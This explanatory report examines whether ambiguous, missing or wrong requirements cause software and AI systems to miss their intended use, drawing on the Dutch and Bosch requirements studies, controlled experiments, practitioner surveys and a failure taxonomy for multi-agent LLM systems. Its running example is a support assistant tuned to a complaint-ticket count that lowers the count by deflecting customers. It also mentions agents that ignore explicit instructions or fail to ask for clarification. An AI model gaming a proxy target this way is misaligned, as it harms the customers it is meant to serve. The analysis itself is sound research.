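# Does clarifying requirements early make AI systems do what was intended?

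## What counts as an ambiguous goal, and what evidence would show that it matters

A software project usually starts with requirements, which are statements of what the system must do or what limits it must respect. Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that collects, writes and checks them, and its standard advice is to settle them early. The usual reason, given by the engineers' association IEEE (1998) in its recommended practice for requirements documents, is that a careful review can reveal omissions and misunderstandings while they are still easy to correct. In AI projects, developers also choose a measured target, the quantity that they train or tune the system to predict or increase, such as cost, clicks or a test score. A system can do very well on its target and still fail the people who asked for it.

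Many engineers suspect that when AI systems fail to do what was intended, the failure begins with a vague or incomplete goal, and that early clarification would prevent it. Clarification here means any step that settles what a requirement means or supplies a missing one, such as a question, a workshop or an agreed definition. The suspicion is plausible, but even a long list of failed projects cannot confirm it.

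### From a wish to a system's behaviour

Suppose a broadband company's director of customer service wants subscribers to have fewer faults and billing errors, and wants staff to fix the remaining ones quickly. This is the intended use, meaning what the people who commission or rely on a system want it to achieve, whether or not they have written it down. The director asks a team for an AI support assistant that will "reduce customer complaints". This is the stated goal, the purpose as its sponsor expresses it. The team uses the monthly count of support tickets labelled "complaint" as its measured target and tunes the assistant to lower it. After launch, the assistant gives long answers, links to help pages and rarely opens a ticket. The count falls by a third, but customers whose connections have failed give up on getting help. This is a specification failure, in which a system meets its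 stated goal or measured target but not its intended use, because the goal was stated ambiguously, incompletely or wrongly.

A goal can be ambiguous because the person stating it has not decided what they want. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes a constructed case in which a manager asks a colleague to look into a client's account, rejects the written risk analysis that comes back, and cannot say what would have been right. Over two more exchanges, the manager asks first for a phone call and then for a short summary. Better wording would not have helped, because the manager had no settled intention. If the broadband director is also undecided, asking "what do you mean by complaints?" forces the director to make a decision.

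Even if the director does know, "complaints" can mean either the problems customers have or the messages they send about them. The director may also never mention that a customer with a dead line must be able to reach a person, because it seems too obvious.

Choosing a measured target then removes the ambiguity without anyone having worked out which meaning was intended. *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* (Kamsties, Berry and Paech, 2001) discusses a rule that a water tank's pumps must be shut off if the level remains above 100 metres for more than 4 seconds. The level varies continually, so the rule could refer to the mean, median, root mean square or minimum level over the past 4 seconds. The engineers took the minimum without noticing that they had made a choice. With large, rapid waves, a single trough every few seconds keeps the minimum under 100 metres,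 so the pumps keep running while the water is dangerously high. Kamsties and colleagues call the result of such a translation "unambiguously wrong". The client can also miss the error, because its experts often cannot read the formal version well enough to spot the change. The broadband company's ticket count removes ambiguity in the same way. It is precise, but the director may never look at how the team defined it.

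Finally, the system may fail to meet a good requirement. The director could have written that the assistant must open a ticket whenever a customer requests one, and the assistant could still fail to do so in one conversation out of five.

### Ambiguous, missing, wrong, or not followed

These faults need different remedies, although they look alike from outside. In each case, the company wanted happier customers and got a system that puts them off.

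| Fault | In the complaints project | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous requirement: at least two reasonable readings lead to different systems | The director means problems, the team reads tickets | Asking which reading the director intends |
| Missing requirement: the intended use demands something that nobody stated | Nobody wrote that customers must be able to reach a person | Asking what else must hold, though no word in the text prompts the question |
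| Wrong requirement: clear, but at odds with the intended use | The director specifies the ticket count in writing | Comparing the target with the intended use |
| Correct requirement, not followed | The assistant ignores a clear rule about opening tickets | An acceptance test: a check, agreed in advance, of whether the system meets the requirement |

Engineers have long distinguished between ambiguous, incomplete and incorrect requirements. IEEE defines a requirements document as unambiguous if every requirement has only one interpretation, complete if (among other things) it includes all significant requirements, and correct if the software shall meet every requirement in it. The document is also the baseline for measuring compliance, so checking the software against it should reveal any correct requirement that was neglected. IEEE adds that no tool or procedure ensures correctness. It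 also says each requirement should be verifiable, meaning that a person or machine can check it at finite and reasonable cost. "Works well" fails that test, and a limit of 20 seconds on response time passes it. But a requirement can be precise and testable and still be the wrong one. The ticket count passes the test, and so would the target of a health-care programme that ranked patients by cost instead of need.

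Ambiguity can be harmless. In *Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering*, Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues consider a rule that a system must send a notification "within a month". If the author does not care whether a month has 30 days or 31, and the programmer realises this, any version will do. A programmer who does not realise it may build an elaborate calendar that works but that nobody needed. Ambiguity is dangerous when the author has a single meaning in mind and neither the author nor the programmer notices the others. Even then the programmer may choose the right meaning by luck, but it becomes less likely that everyone will as testers and manual writers each make their own guess. *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (2026) counts a flaw in a requirement as a defect only if it affects some later activity, and *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark for AI models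 that carry out long tasks, has a category for benign gaps.

The economic theory of incomplete contracts explains why people cannot remove every gap from a goal in advance. The parties to a contract cannot foresee every situation or describe all the ones they do foresee in terms that a court could check, and extra clauses often cost more than they are worth. Contracts between people still work because law and custom supply the unwritten terms. A clerk whose manager asks for fewer complaints knows not to unplug the telephones, even though nobody said so. A goal given to an AI system is incomplete in the same way, but a system tuned only to lower a ticket count cannot draw on law and custom unless its developers build them in.

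Failed projects are easy to misread because an investigator who goes back to one will always find something that its goal left open, and would find something in the successful projects too.

### What "predicts" demands

Call a goal vague if readers at the outset could point to an ambiguous or missing requirement that would change what the team builds, and clear otherwise. (Linguists use "vague" more narrowly, for a meaning that shades off by degrees.) Vague goals predict specification failure if the failure rate among projects with vague goals is higher than the rate among projects with clear ones. With invented numbers for 100 projects:

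| | Specification failure | None | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 15 | 35 | 50 | 30% |
| Clear goal | 5 | 45 | 50 | 10% |

The ratio of the two failure rates is 3, so a vague goal triples the risk of failure. Most projects with vague goals still succeed, and five with clear goals fail, presumably because their requirements were clear but wrong.

Now suppose that a researcher has only a file of the 20 failures. Fifteen had vague goals and five had clear ones, and it is tempting to report that vagueness lay behind three quarters of them. But the same file fits very different worlds, depending on how many of the 100 projects began with a vague goal:

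| Projects with vague goals | Failure rate, vague | Failure rate, clear | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 of 50, or 30% | 5 of 50, or 10% | 3 |
| 75 | 15 of 75, or 20% | 5 of 25, or 20% | 1 |
| 90 | 15 of 90, or 17% | 5 of 10, or 50% | 1/3 |

In the middle row, vagueness makes no difference, and in the last row, clear goals are riskier than vague ones. The ratio is 15/5 times the number of clear projects divided by the number of vague ones, but the file contains only the 15 and the 5.

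Medical researchers call such a file a case series. As *Clarifying the distinction between case series and cohort studies* explains, it yields neither an absolute risk nor a relative one. *Method to estimate relative risk using exposed proportion and case group data* shows how to estimate relative risk if another source establishes how common the suspected cause is in the whole population. For AI projects, that source would be a census of goals at the start, including those of projects that went well. Researchers in other fields also make the mistake of choosing cases by outcome. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, a 1990 article on comparative politics, Geddes tested the arguments of three well-known studies on cases selected without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed each time.

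Public records of AI failures are also incomplete. The AI Incident Database collects mostly English-language media reports, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that such data reflect reporting behaviour more than how often failures occur. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the steps before a failure enters a public database: somebody must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and the report must then reach the database and fall within its scope. Dramatic harm to vocal people is more likely to get that far. If a support assistant wears customers down, nobody might ever detect the harm. If all 15 vague-goal failures were recorded but only 3 of the 5 clear-goal ones were, even a researcher who knew that goals were split evenly between vague and clear would compute a ratio of 5 instead of the true 3.

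### Hindsight and confounding

Even with a complete set of projects, someone would still have to decide which goals were vague, and the answer may depend on who decides and when. "Reduce customer complaints" may seem clear to everyone before launch, but a second reading becomes obvious once the assistant has started turning customers away.

A study of doctors shows how strongly an outcome can affect such a judgement. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) paired each of 21 summaries of anaesthetic complications with a copy that differed only in the severity of the injury. Experienced anaesthesiologists were about 30% more likely to judge the care substandard when the injury was severe. Fischhoff's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* had earlier described "creeping determinism", the tendency to see a reported outcome as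 having been relatively inevitable. That finding is well known, but its replication record is mixed. Its page in FORRT's atlas of replications lists one success, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The anaesthesia study is more relevant here because its reviewers were judging whether earlier work had been good enough.

Even a little hindsight can make vague goals seem linked to failure when they aren't. Suppose 50 projects have vague goals and 50 have clear ones, and 10 in each group fail, so the failure rates are equal. Reviewers who know the outcomes reread the 10 clear goals that failed and decide that 5 of them were vague. The vague group now has 15 failures in 55 projects and the clear group has 5 in 45, so the vague group's failure rate appears about 2.5 times as high. Researchers can avoid this by having people rate each goal as it stood on the first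 day, without telling them how the project ended.

Confounding is harder to deal with. A weak manager may fail to pin down the goal and may also skimp on testing, hire badly and ignore early warnings. Suppose 40 of the 100 projects have weak managers, half of those 40 fail regardless of how clear their goals are, and no well-managed project fails. If 30 of the badly managed projects started with a vague goal and 10 with a clear one, 15 of the vague projects and 5 of the clear ones would fail. With 50 vague goals and 50 clear ones overall, these are the same figures as in the first table, including the threefold risk, yet clarifying the goals would not have prevented any failures. Vagueness would still be a useful warning sign, but the case for early clarification depends on clearer goals preventing failures.

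*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) uses a standard formula from epidemiology for how strong such a hidden cause would have to be. To explain away an observed ratio RR entirely, the hidden cause must raise the chance of both the suspected cause and the outcome by a factor of at least RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). For a ratio of 3, that is about 5.4. This figure assumes the hidden cause is tied equally strongly to both; if one tie is weaker, the other must be stronger. In the example, weak managers are only three times as common among the vague projects, but every failure happens under one of them.

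### Which evidence can bear more weight

Retrospective case studies are the weakest evidence on whether vague goals raise the risk of failure, because they have no comparison group and the writer already knows the outcome. They can show in detail how a misunderstanding in a meeting ended up in a product, and one well-documented failure with a clear goal is enough to refute the idea that clarity suffices. Surveys cover more projects, but they collect what practitioners remember and believe, so they are also subject to hindsight bias.

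Defect records are better if engineers classify each fault by a common scheme while fixing it, because hindsight can bias causes assigned afterwards. Good records can show what share of faults began with an ambiguous requirement. But they seldom count the ambiguous requirements that did no harm, which are also missing from the file of 20 failures.

A matched comparison supplies that column by setting projects with vague goals beside otherwise similar projects with clear goals. In the example above, it would have exposed the confounding, because half of the badly managed projects failed whether their goals were vague (15 of 30) or clear (5 of 10). However, researchers can match projects only on what they have thought to measure. A controlled experiment avoids this limit by changing the wording and holding the rest fixed. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with instructions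 to AI agents. Such an experiment is less realistic, since the experimenter creates the gaps in the instructions and the tasks are far smaller than a project with a budget and a director.

The stronger kind of evidence has been scarce in conventional software. *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (2024) reanalyses what it describes as one of the only known controlled experiments on requirements quality, and finds that the few other empirical studies are often confounded. *Requirements Quality Research* (Frattini, Montgomery and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 57 publications on what makes a requirement good or bad. Seventeen did not mention any effect on later work. Of the other 40, 19 only hypothesised an effect, 10 took it from another publication, and 11 argued from their own evidence.

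## Conventional software: how many defects came from ambiguous requirements

Software engineers have long warned against ambiguous requirements, but few researchers have checked their effects in a real project. *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (De Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010) examines a Dutch data-processing system that seemed to have failed because of ambiguous requirements. Work began in December 2007. About 80 people spent more than 40,000 hours on it, against an initial estimate of 10,000, and an independent test team then found over 100 blocking issues. The project was cancelled in May 2009. The contractor was convinced that ambiguity in the requirements was an important cause of many of the issues.

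### A cancelled Dutch project

De Bruijn and Dekkers first measured how ambiguous the requirements document was. They gave a sample of 102 of its 279 requirements to two requirements engineers and a software engineer who knew nothing about the project. Each wrote down what they took every requirement to mean, and then the three met to compare. Anyone who claimed a different reading had to support it with an argument or an example. The panel agreed on a single meaning for 36 requirements, found two meanings for 41 and three for 25, so 66 of the 102 were ambiguous. Reviewers with a linguistic checklist flagged 82 requirements, and a program that parses Dutch found more than one grammatical structure in 94, though many of those structures make no difference to a human reader.

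They then turned to the issues. The test team had reported 256, of which 125 were blocking or urgent, and 109 of those remained after de Bruijn and Dekkers set aside complaints about matters such as incomplete documentation. They examined 40 of the 109: five that looked like cases of ambiguity on a first reading, and 35 that they picked at random. They blamed ambiguity for an issue only if it met all four of these conditions:

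1. The implementation satisfied the requirement.
2. The test team rejected it because of a different but also valid reading.
3. The test team was not just preferring another solution where the requirement left the choice to the contractor.
4. Clearer wording would have prevented the difference in interpretation.

One of the 40 issues came from an ambiguous requirement, which was that batch programs should finish "within a reasonable time frame". The test team thought they took too long, and speeding them up took roughly 550 hours, about 2% of the budget overrun. Of the other 39 issues, 27 were implementation faults and 5 came from missing requirements. Three concerned existing features that the test team had not found, three could not be reproduced, and one was a request for something new.

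These numbers allow an estimate of how many ambiguous requirements did no visible harm, which defect records usually leave out. If the panel's rate holds for the whole document, about 180 of the 279 requirements were ambiguous. Scaling the sample up to all 109 issues suggests that ambiguity caused between one and three of them, depending on whether the one issue traced to ambiguity was among the five hand-picked issues or the 35 random ones. On that estimate, fewer than 2% of the ambiguous requirements led to a serious issue of this kind. Because the sample is small, the true number of issues could be as high as ten, but that would still be only about 6% of the ambiguous requirements. De Bruijn and Dekkers did not compare how often ambiguous and clear requirements had serious issues of any kind, so their data cannot show whether ambiguity raised the risk.

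The four conditions are also strict. In one issue, testers reported that users could not control the application from the keyboard, although this was required. The contractor had built keyboard controls, but not the ones the testers expected. De Bruijn and Dekkers accepted that the requirement was vague and that this had caused a misunderstanding. They still classified the issue as a feature the test team had not found, because the vagueness was deliberate and left the contractor free to choose a design. A more lenient judge might have counted it as ambiguity.

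A bigger limitation is that the conditions only capture disagreements between developers and testers. If both groups misunderstood the customer in the same way, nobody would have filed an issue.

The figure of 27 implementation faults is also uncertain. De Bruijn and Dekkers rechecked 13 of them and could find no matching requirement for 9. The contractor had thought these complaints reasonable and labelled them as bugs without much discussion. De Bruijn and Dekkers would classify the nine as requests for new features. But if the customer needed those features to use the system, they were missing requirements, and the count of missing requirements rises from 5 to as many as 14 out of 40. De Bruijn and Dekkers did not recheck the other 14 implementation faults.

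### Did the workshops work?

Ambiguity might have done a lot of damage in the Dutch project if nobody had dealt with it, so the result doesn't show that ambiguity matters little. The contractor knew from the start that the requirements were unclear. It held workshops with the customer to clarify them, with 180 hours budgeted for the workshops, and wrote an elaborate design. De Bruijn and Dekkers lean toward this view, writing that both teams found ways to cope and that this took a substantial investment from the developers.

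If so, the workshops were worth the time. They took less than half a percent of the project's hours, and improving the slow batch programs alone took three times as many. However, ambiguity may also have taken up time that was never recorded in the issue tracker. The project overran by 30,000 hours, and its data do not show how many of those went on working out what the requirements meant.

The workshops may not deserve all the credit. The test team had little contact with the developers and based its findings on the original document, and the customer never formally agreed to the design. The workshops could help the developers understand what the customer meant, but they could not do this for testers still working from the original text. Yet the two groups rarely disagreed about what a requirement meant. Either the testers mostly reached the same interpretations on their own, from context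 and common sense, or they were lenient about interpretations that differed from theirs. A similar project with an equally unclear document and no workshops would help settle the question, but de Bruijn and Dekkers studied only one project.

### Choosing a meaning without noticing

De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that the contractor's awareness of the problem protected the project. They cite an earlier observation that the biggest danger is unconscious disambiguation, in which a reader settles on one meaning of an ambiguous statement without noticing that there is another. The engineers who took the water level in a tank to mean its minimum made this mistake. A developer who sees only one meaning has no reason to ask the customer what was meant.

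The panel of three professionals also overlooked an ambiguity at least once. One requirement called for an overview of old and new values "with difference percentages". All three took this to mean the difference between the two values as a percentage, and classed the requirement as unambiguous. De Bruijn and Dekkers point out that it doesn't specify which value to divide by. If a figure rises from 80 to 100, the difference is 25% of the old value but 20% of the new one. In all, the checklist reviewers found ambiguities in 28 requirements on which the panel had agreed. Many of these were surely harmless, but agreement among readers is weak evidence that a text has only one meaning. De Bruijn and Dekkers attribute some of the panel's agreement to its members' identical IT background, and a customer from another profession might have read the same words differently.

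This leads them to speculate that a requirements document that looks poor prompts people to ask questions, while one that looks good may give them false confidence. If so, ambiguity would do most of its damage in polished documents, and a project whose document everyone distrusted would be one of the least likely places to find that damage. They did not test this, but suggested repeating the study on projects with better-regarded documents.

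The researchers rewrote five ambiguous requirements according to published rules, which took about half a day. The panel then found a single meaning in four of the five. The average length rose from 25 words to 46, but the panel had no trouble with the longer versions. The fifth requirement still contained a vague word, and removing it would have meant prescribing a solution the customer had not asked for. Nobody checked the new versions with the customer, so the panel may have agreed on meanings the customer did not intend.

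### The Bosch record

The Dutch study was a retrospective search for the causes of one project's failure. Langenfeld, Post and Podelski used records from a project that was going well at the car-parts maker Bosch. In *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, they classified all 588 defects that engineers had reported over four and a half years in the system requirements of a voltage converter for hybrid cars. The product had passed thorough testing by Bosch and its customer and was six months away from production. Reviewers had caught 509 of the defects when they checked the requirements, and the other 79 came to light later, for instance in design reviews or vehicle tests. The categories follow the IEEE's list of what makes a good requirements document.

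| Kind of defect | Caught in requirements review | Found later | Total | Share found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 175 | 30 | 205 | 15% |
| Incomplete | 135 | 19 | 154 | 12% |
| Ambiguous | 41 | 7 | 48 | 15% |
| Inconsistent | 22 | 9 | 31 | 29% |
| Other (such as hard to trace or modify) | 136 | 14 | 150 | 9% |
| All | 509 | 79 | 588 | 13% |

Ambiguous requirements made up 8% of the defects, far less than incorrect ones (35%) or incomplete ones (26%). Reviewers missed 7 of the 48 ambiguous requirements (14.6%), about the same rate as for the other defects (72 of 540, or 13.3%). With so few cases, the data would fit a true miss rate for ambiguous requirements anywhere between about 7% and 27%. The ambiguous requirements that reviewers missed took an average of 11 working hours each to fix, less than the incomplete ones (17) or the inconsistent ones (29).

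Many of the incorrect requirements were unambiguous. For example, seven that surfaced only after the review had a wrong sign or a wrong comparison, such as "less than" instead of "greater than".

Other incorrect requirements began as open questions. In seven cases, engineers entered a plausible provisional value so that they could run a test before the hardware data arrived, then forgot to replace it. The record lists these requirements as incorrect, which they were by the time of the review, but a guess left in place calls for a different remedy than a wrong sign does. A defect's category describes the requirement at the time someone found the defect, and can hide an earlier stage when the requirement was missing or undecided.

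The Bosch figures probably also understate how much ambiguity there was. Engineers reported 48 ambiguous requirements in a set that had grown to around 2,000 by the end of the project, or about 2%, against 65% in the Dutch sample. Some of the gap must reflect better writing at Bosch, where engineers phrased functional requirements to fit a restricted form of natural language and a test engineer sat in on every review. But the two studies also counted different things. The Dutch panel looked for second meanings, while the Bosch engineers reported only what struck them as a defect in the course of their work. If every reviewer resolved an ambiguity in the same way without noticing it, it was not recorded.

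In one example from Langenfeld and colleagues, some requirements used the word "average" without specifying which samples to include. Different readings produce different numbers, and the wrong number may not look wrong. None of the 85 defects that they traced to wording turned up after the requirements review. They note that the reviewers may have caught every wording problem, or that any problems the reviewers missed may never have caused a defect that anyone detected.

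The classification is only moderately reliable. When Langenfeld and colleagues checked it on 16 reports, the raters agreed on 75% of them. Because there are far more incorrect requirements than ambiguous ones, reclassifying a small share of the incorrect ones would greatly change the ambiguous count. If one in ten of the "incorrect" requirements was really an ambiguous one that somebody had misread, the number of ambiguous requirements would rise from 48 to nearly 70, which is still less than half the number of incomplete ones.

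The exact ranking of the categories may not hold for other projects. Langenfeld and colleagues compare their record with Lauesen and Vinter's earlier analysis of two small specifications for a system that locates sources of noise. In that analysis, about 60% of the requirements defects came from unstated demands, more than twice the share of incomplete requirements at Bosch.

### Experiments with flawed requirements

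In both projects, people could talk to each other, compare a requirement with those around it, and correct a misreading before it caused harm. Experimenters can remove most of these safeguards to isolate the effect of a flawed sentence.

Frattini, Fucci and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality*, gave 25 people, 19 of them practitioners, four one-sentence requirements adapted from the specification of a system that processes data from a Mars mission. For each sentence, participants drew a domain model, a diagram of the things the requirement involves and the links between them. One sentence had no flaws, one had a verb in the passive voice, one had an ambiguous pronoun, and one had both flaws. In the sentence with only the ambiguous pronoun, a data processing unit stores measurements for scientific evaluation, and "it" must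 comply with certain data storage principles. Grammatically, "it" could refer to the unit, the measurements or the evaluation.

Frattini and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results and used it to simulate how people would do with each sentence. Compared with the sentence that had no flaws, the one with the ambiguous pronoun led to more wrong links in 45% of the simulated cases and fewer in 5%. The figures for the passive voice were 12% and 11%, which amounts to no effect.

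The passive voice did make people leave out links somewhat more often. *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (2024) reports a similar result from the reanalysis of an earlier student experiment, in which passive sentences led to more missing links in about 34% of cases, fewer in 17% and the same number in 48%. A passive sentence often omits who is supposed to act, but in another study that Frattini and colleagues describe, experts judged most passive requirements to be unproblematic because the surrounding text made up for the missing information. Readers seem to be better at filling in such information than at noticing that a pronoun could refer to something else. In an experiment by Kamsties and colleagues, which Frattini and colleagues also mention, students translating requirements into a more formal notation misinterpreted between 20% and 37% of the ambiguous pronouns.

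Only one sentence in the new experiment had an ambiguous pronoun and no other flaw. If that sentence was also harder to understand for some other reason, the experiment's statistics, though careful, cannot separate that effect from the pronoun's. A wrong line in a diagram that someone drew alone in about seven minutes is also very different from a fault in a finished product.

That distance may be why the experiments show much more harm from ambiguity than the field studies do. Frattini and colleagues acknowledge the contrast, writing that the scarce empirical work on ambiguity in general finds a negligible effect on later stages of development. They cite the Dutch study and a 2013 evaluation, *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected* (Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues, 2013). The two kinds of result are compatible if people often misread ambiguous sentences but then correct most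 of their misreadings with the help of colleagues, context and testing. Frattini and colleagues found a hint of this in their own data, where participants who knew more about the subject drew fewer wrong links from the ambiguous pronoun, although the estimate was very uncertain.

Requirements that are clear but wrong may be harder to recover from. In *Does Quality of Requirements Specifications matter?*, Mund, Femmer and colleagues (2017) had 41 students write test cases from part of a real industrial specification, in 45 minutes and without asking questions. About half received a version with two false statements. The absurd one was that the system shows an error message if the data are complete and valid. The plausible one was that an algorithm checks new records before they become active, whereas the company wanted an employee to approve them.

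Of the students given the absurd statement, 80% noticed a problem, but only 47% wrote a correct test. Nobody noticed the plausible error, and every test based on it was wrong. When students had the correct text, all of their tests on these two points were right. Mund and colleagues had briefed half of the students on the business process beforehand, including the correct behaviour in both cases. The briefing made no clear difference to how students handled the absurd error and no difference at all for the plausible one.

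The same experiment included five requirements that Mund and colleagues had turned into negative statements, such as "the user cannot select more than one company at a time". Style guides advise against negative statements because they consider them harder to understand. The students' tests were about as accurate for the negative versions as for the positive ones. Students left the negative versions out of their tests more often, by 13 percentage points, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

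Mund and colleagues did not test ambiguity, and their participants were students whose test cases were, by their own account, rather poor. Still, the plausible but false statement about the algorithm shows why a clear requirement can be dangerous. Some readers will interpret an ambiguous pronoun correctly and others won't, and their disagreement may alert them to the problem. The false statement led everyone to the same wrong test, so comparing notes would not have helped. Only somebody who checked the text against what the company wanted could have caught the error. Some of the students tried to ask questions at the start, and one wrote that she would have liked to ask the customer.

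### Why practitioners and defect counts disagree

Practitioners give unclear requirements more weight than the defect counts do. Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, report on a survey, known as NaPiRE, of 228 companies in ten countries. A representative of each company looked at a list of 21 problems with requirements and picked the five most critical. Respondents also marked which of these they considered a major cause of project failure. These were the four most common choices:

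| Problem | Companies that picked it | Of those, share that blamed it for project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 39% |
| Poor communication between project team and customer | 93 (41%) | 48% |
| Moving targets, such as changing goals | 76 (33%) | 51% |
| Underspecified requirements that are too abstract | 76 (33%) | 37% |

The last item is the closest to ambiguity, since in the questionnaire it continued "and allow for various interpretations". A third of the companies picked it. By comparison, ambiguous requirements were 8% of the defects at Bosch and caused one serious issue in 40 in the Dutch project.

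These percentages measure different things. The NaPiRE figure is a share of companies, and each company could choose five of 21 problems. If they had all chosen at random, each problem would have appeared in 24% of the answers. The 33% for underspecified requirements is modestly above that, while the 48% for incomplete or hidden requirements is double. In both the survey and the Bosch record, missing requirements cause more trouble than ambiguous ones.

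The results also depend on the categories used. Incorrect requirements were the most common kind of defect at Bosch, but the NaPiRE list had no item for a requirement that is simply wrong. (One item mentions "potentially wrong" requirements, but only as part of a conflict between innovation and the need for formal acceptance.) Respondents also couldn't choose faulty implementation, the largest group in the Dutch project, because the question was about problems with requirements. Respondents whose worst problem was a clear but mistaken requirement had to choose a different item.

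The problems on the survey's list also overlapped, so respondents had to decide how to classify what they had seen. When Méndez Fernández and colleagues asked what had caused the problems, 29 companies said that requirements had remained too abstract, which was itself one of the problems on the list. Another 20 said that the customer did not know what they wanted. Such a customer might produce an abstract requirement at first, a missing one later, and then one that keeps changing. A respondent could reasonably pick any of the three. A defect record would show only the form the problem had taken when an engineer wrote the report.

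The advantage of surveys is that they can capture work that leaves no defect behind. If a team spends weeks working out what a customer meant and then builds the right thing, the defect count for ambiguity is zero, but the team can report those weeks in a survey. Defect counts rely less on memory, because someone has to examine each fault separately rather than recall which faults were typical.

The Dutch contractor illustrates both points. A survey in 2009 would presumably have counted it as another company that blamed ambiguity for a failed project. Ambiguity explained almost none of the issues that the testers found, but blaming it was convenient because the customer is partly at fault for an unclear document and not for a faulty implementation. Still, the contractor had struggled with an unclear document for a year and a half, and the list of issues reflected hardly any of that effort.

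## What AI project teams say went wrong, and one project observed as its goal was set

Like the Dutch contractor, many AI developers trace failed projects to a misunderstood problem. A widely quoted source for this is *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, a 2024 report by the American policy institute RAND. RAND asked 65 data scientists and engineers why AI projects fail, and turned their answers into a list of causes and recommendations. The technology site TechSpot reports that the interviewees had at least five years' experience building AI models in industry or academia.

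The first cause listed is that people in industry often misunderstand, or miscommunicate, what problem they need AI to solve. The others are a lack of suitable data, too little investment in infrastructure, technology that is not yet good enough, and failures that start with the technical staff.

The top cause may rank first partly because it is so broad. In the broadband example, it would cover a director who has not decided what "complaints" means, one who knows but doesn't explain, and one who clearly asks for the wrong thing. An early question might help in all three cases, but only the first two involve a vague goal. RAND also advises leaders to commit each product team to a specific problem for at least a year. This guards against goals that keep changing, which can happen even when they are clearly stated.

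RAND groups its findings on misunderstood problems under "leadership-driven failures", and most of the people it interviewed were those who received leaders' requests. Managers asked about the same projects might have ranked the causes differently, although the interviewees also described failures from the bottom up.

The report is better known for the claim that 80% of AI projects fail, which RAND did not measure. RAND introduces the figure with "By some estimates", as quoted in the blog post *AI Apocalypse*, and ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* correctly attributes it to research that RAND cites. Other outlets present the rate as RAND's own result, including Tom's Hardware in *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail*, which adds that the interviews established the reasons for it. Even an accurate overall failure rate would not show whether vague goals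 make projects more likely to fail.

### What practitioners blame

*Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) provides figures rather than a ranking like RAND's. The researchers surveyed practitioners between January and April 2022, and a paper led by Alves published the results on requirements in 2023. Of the 276 people who responded, 188 from 25 countries completed the survey. The researchers recruited them through partner companies and social media, so the sample is not random. Of the 175 who named their country, 72 were in Brazil and 31 in Turkey. Most worked on models that sort cases into categories or predict a number, and all answered before ChatGPT came out.

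Participants described in their own words what had led to project failure, whereas the companies in the NaPiRE survey picked from a list. Kalinowski and colleagues sorted the answers into categories and counted only the first cause each person named, which gave 139 causes.

| Cause of failure named first | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problem understanding | 31 | 22% |
| Data quality | 12 | 9% |
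| Managing expectations | 10 | 7% |
| Incomplete or incorrect requirements | 9 | 6% |
| Data collection | 9 | 6% |
| Insufficient data | 9 | 6% |
| Lack of domain knowledge | 8 | 6% |

Problem understanding is well ahead of any other single cause, which agrees with RAND. But its lead depends on how finely the other causes are divided. The eight separate labels for trouble with data together account for 46 answers, or 33%. Pooling problem understanding with requirements, scope and domain knowledge gives 52 answers, or 37%. With so few answers, the gap between 52 and 46 could easily be chance.

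"Problem understanding" is also a loose label, since it could mean a vague goal or a clear goal that the developers didn't understand. No category of project failure is called "unclear goals", but that label does appear in another question, where participants could list up to three problems with the early phase in which a team works out what to build. Of 249 answers, 17 were about unclear goals (7%) and 13 about unclear requirements (5%). Another 56 were about problem understanding, 29 about managing expectations and 25 about clients or experts who were unavailable or uninterested. So only about one answer in eight was explicitly about unclear goals or requirements, even though the question covered the phase where clarity should matter most.

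The bigger difficulty is that the survey counted a project as a failure only if it never led to a released product, or if somebody cancelled it because it did not deliver the expected results. By this definition, the broadband company's support assistant would be a success, because the company launched it and the ticket count fell. The survey therefore provides little evidence about specification failure, since it mostly covers projects that never went into use. Participants said that about 45% of the projects they had worked on had gone into production, which would put the failure rate at roughly 55% if none of the others were still under way.

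### Failed agents and the word "specification"

Records of AI systems' actions don't rely on anyone's memory, though someone still has to label them. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven systems in which several language models divide up a task and send each other messages. Six expert annotators helped to analyse the systems on more than 200 tasks, and the researchers sorted the failures into 14 types.

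The largest group of failures received 44.2% of all the marks that annotators gave. Agents that repeated steps, lost track of the conversation or failed to stop when they should have account for 30.9% of all marks. Agents that disobeyed the task specification account for 11.8%, and agents that stepped outside their assigned role for 1.5%. The group was once called "specification", which could give the impression that unclear instructions were behind nearly half of the failures. Cemri and colleagues later renamed it "system design issues", which fits better.

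*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same categories to study its own agents, describes disobeying the task specification as ignoring explicit instructions. In this report's terms, the requirement was correct but the system did not follow it. In an example from Cemri and colleagues, agents asked for a version of the word game Wordle still did not follow the request after the researchers made it clearer.

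The type of failure closest to ambiguity is "fail to ask for clarification", where an agent goes ahead although something is unclear. It is in a different group, for misalignment between agents, and received 6.8% of the marks. Some of those cases may have begun with an unclear message from another agent rather than from the user. The labels are also imprecise. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) matches two of its own types of failure, "scope distortion" and "instruction over evidence", to disobeying the task specification, but notes that its matches are approximate.

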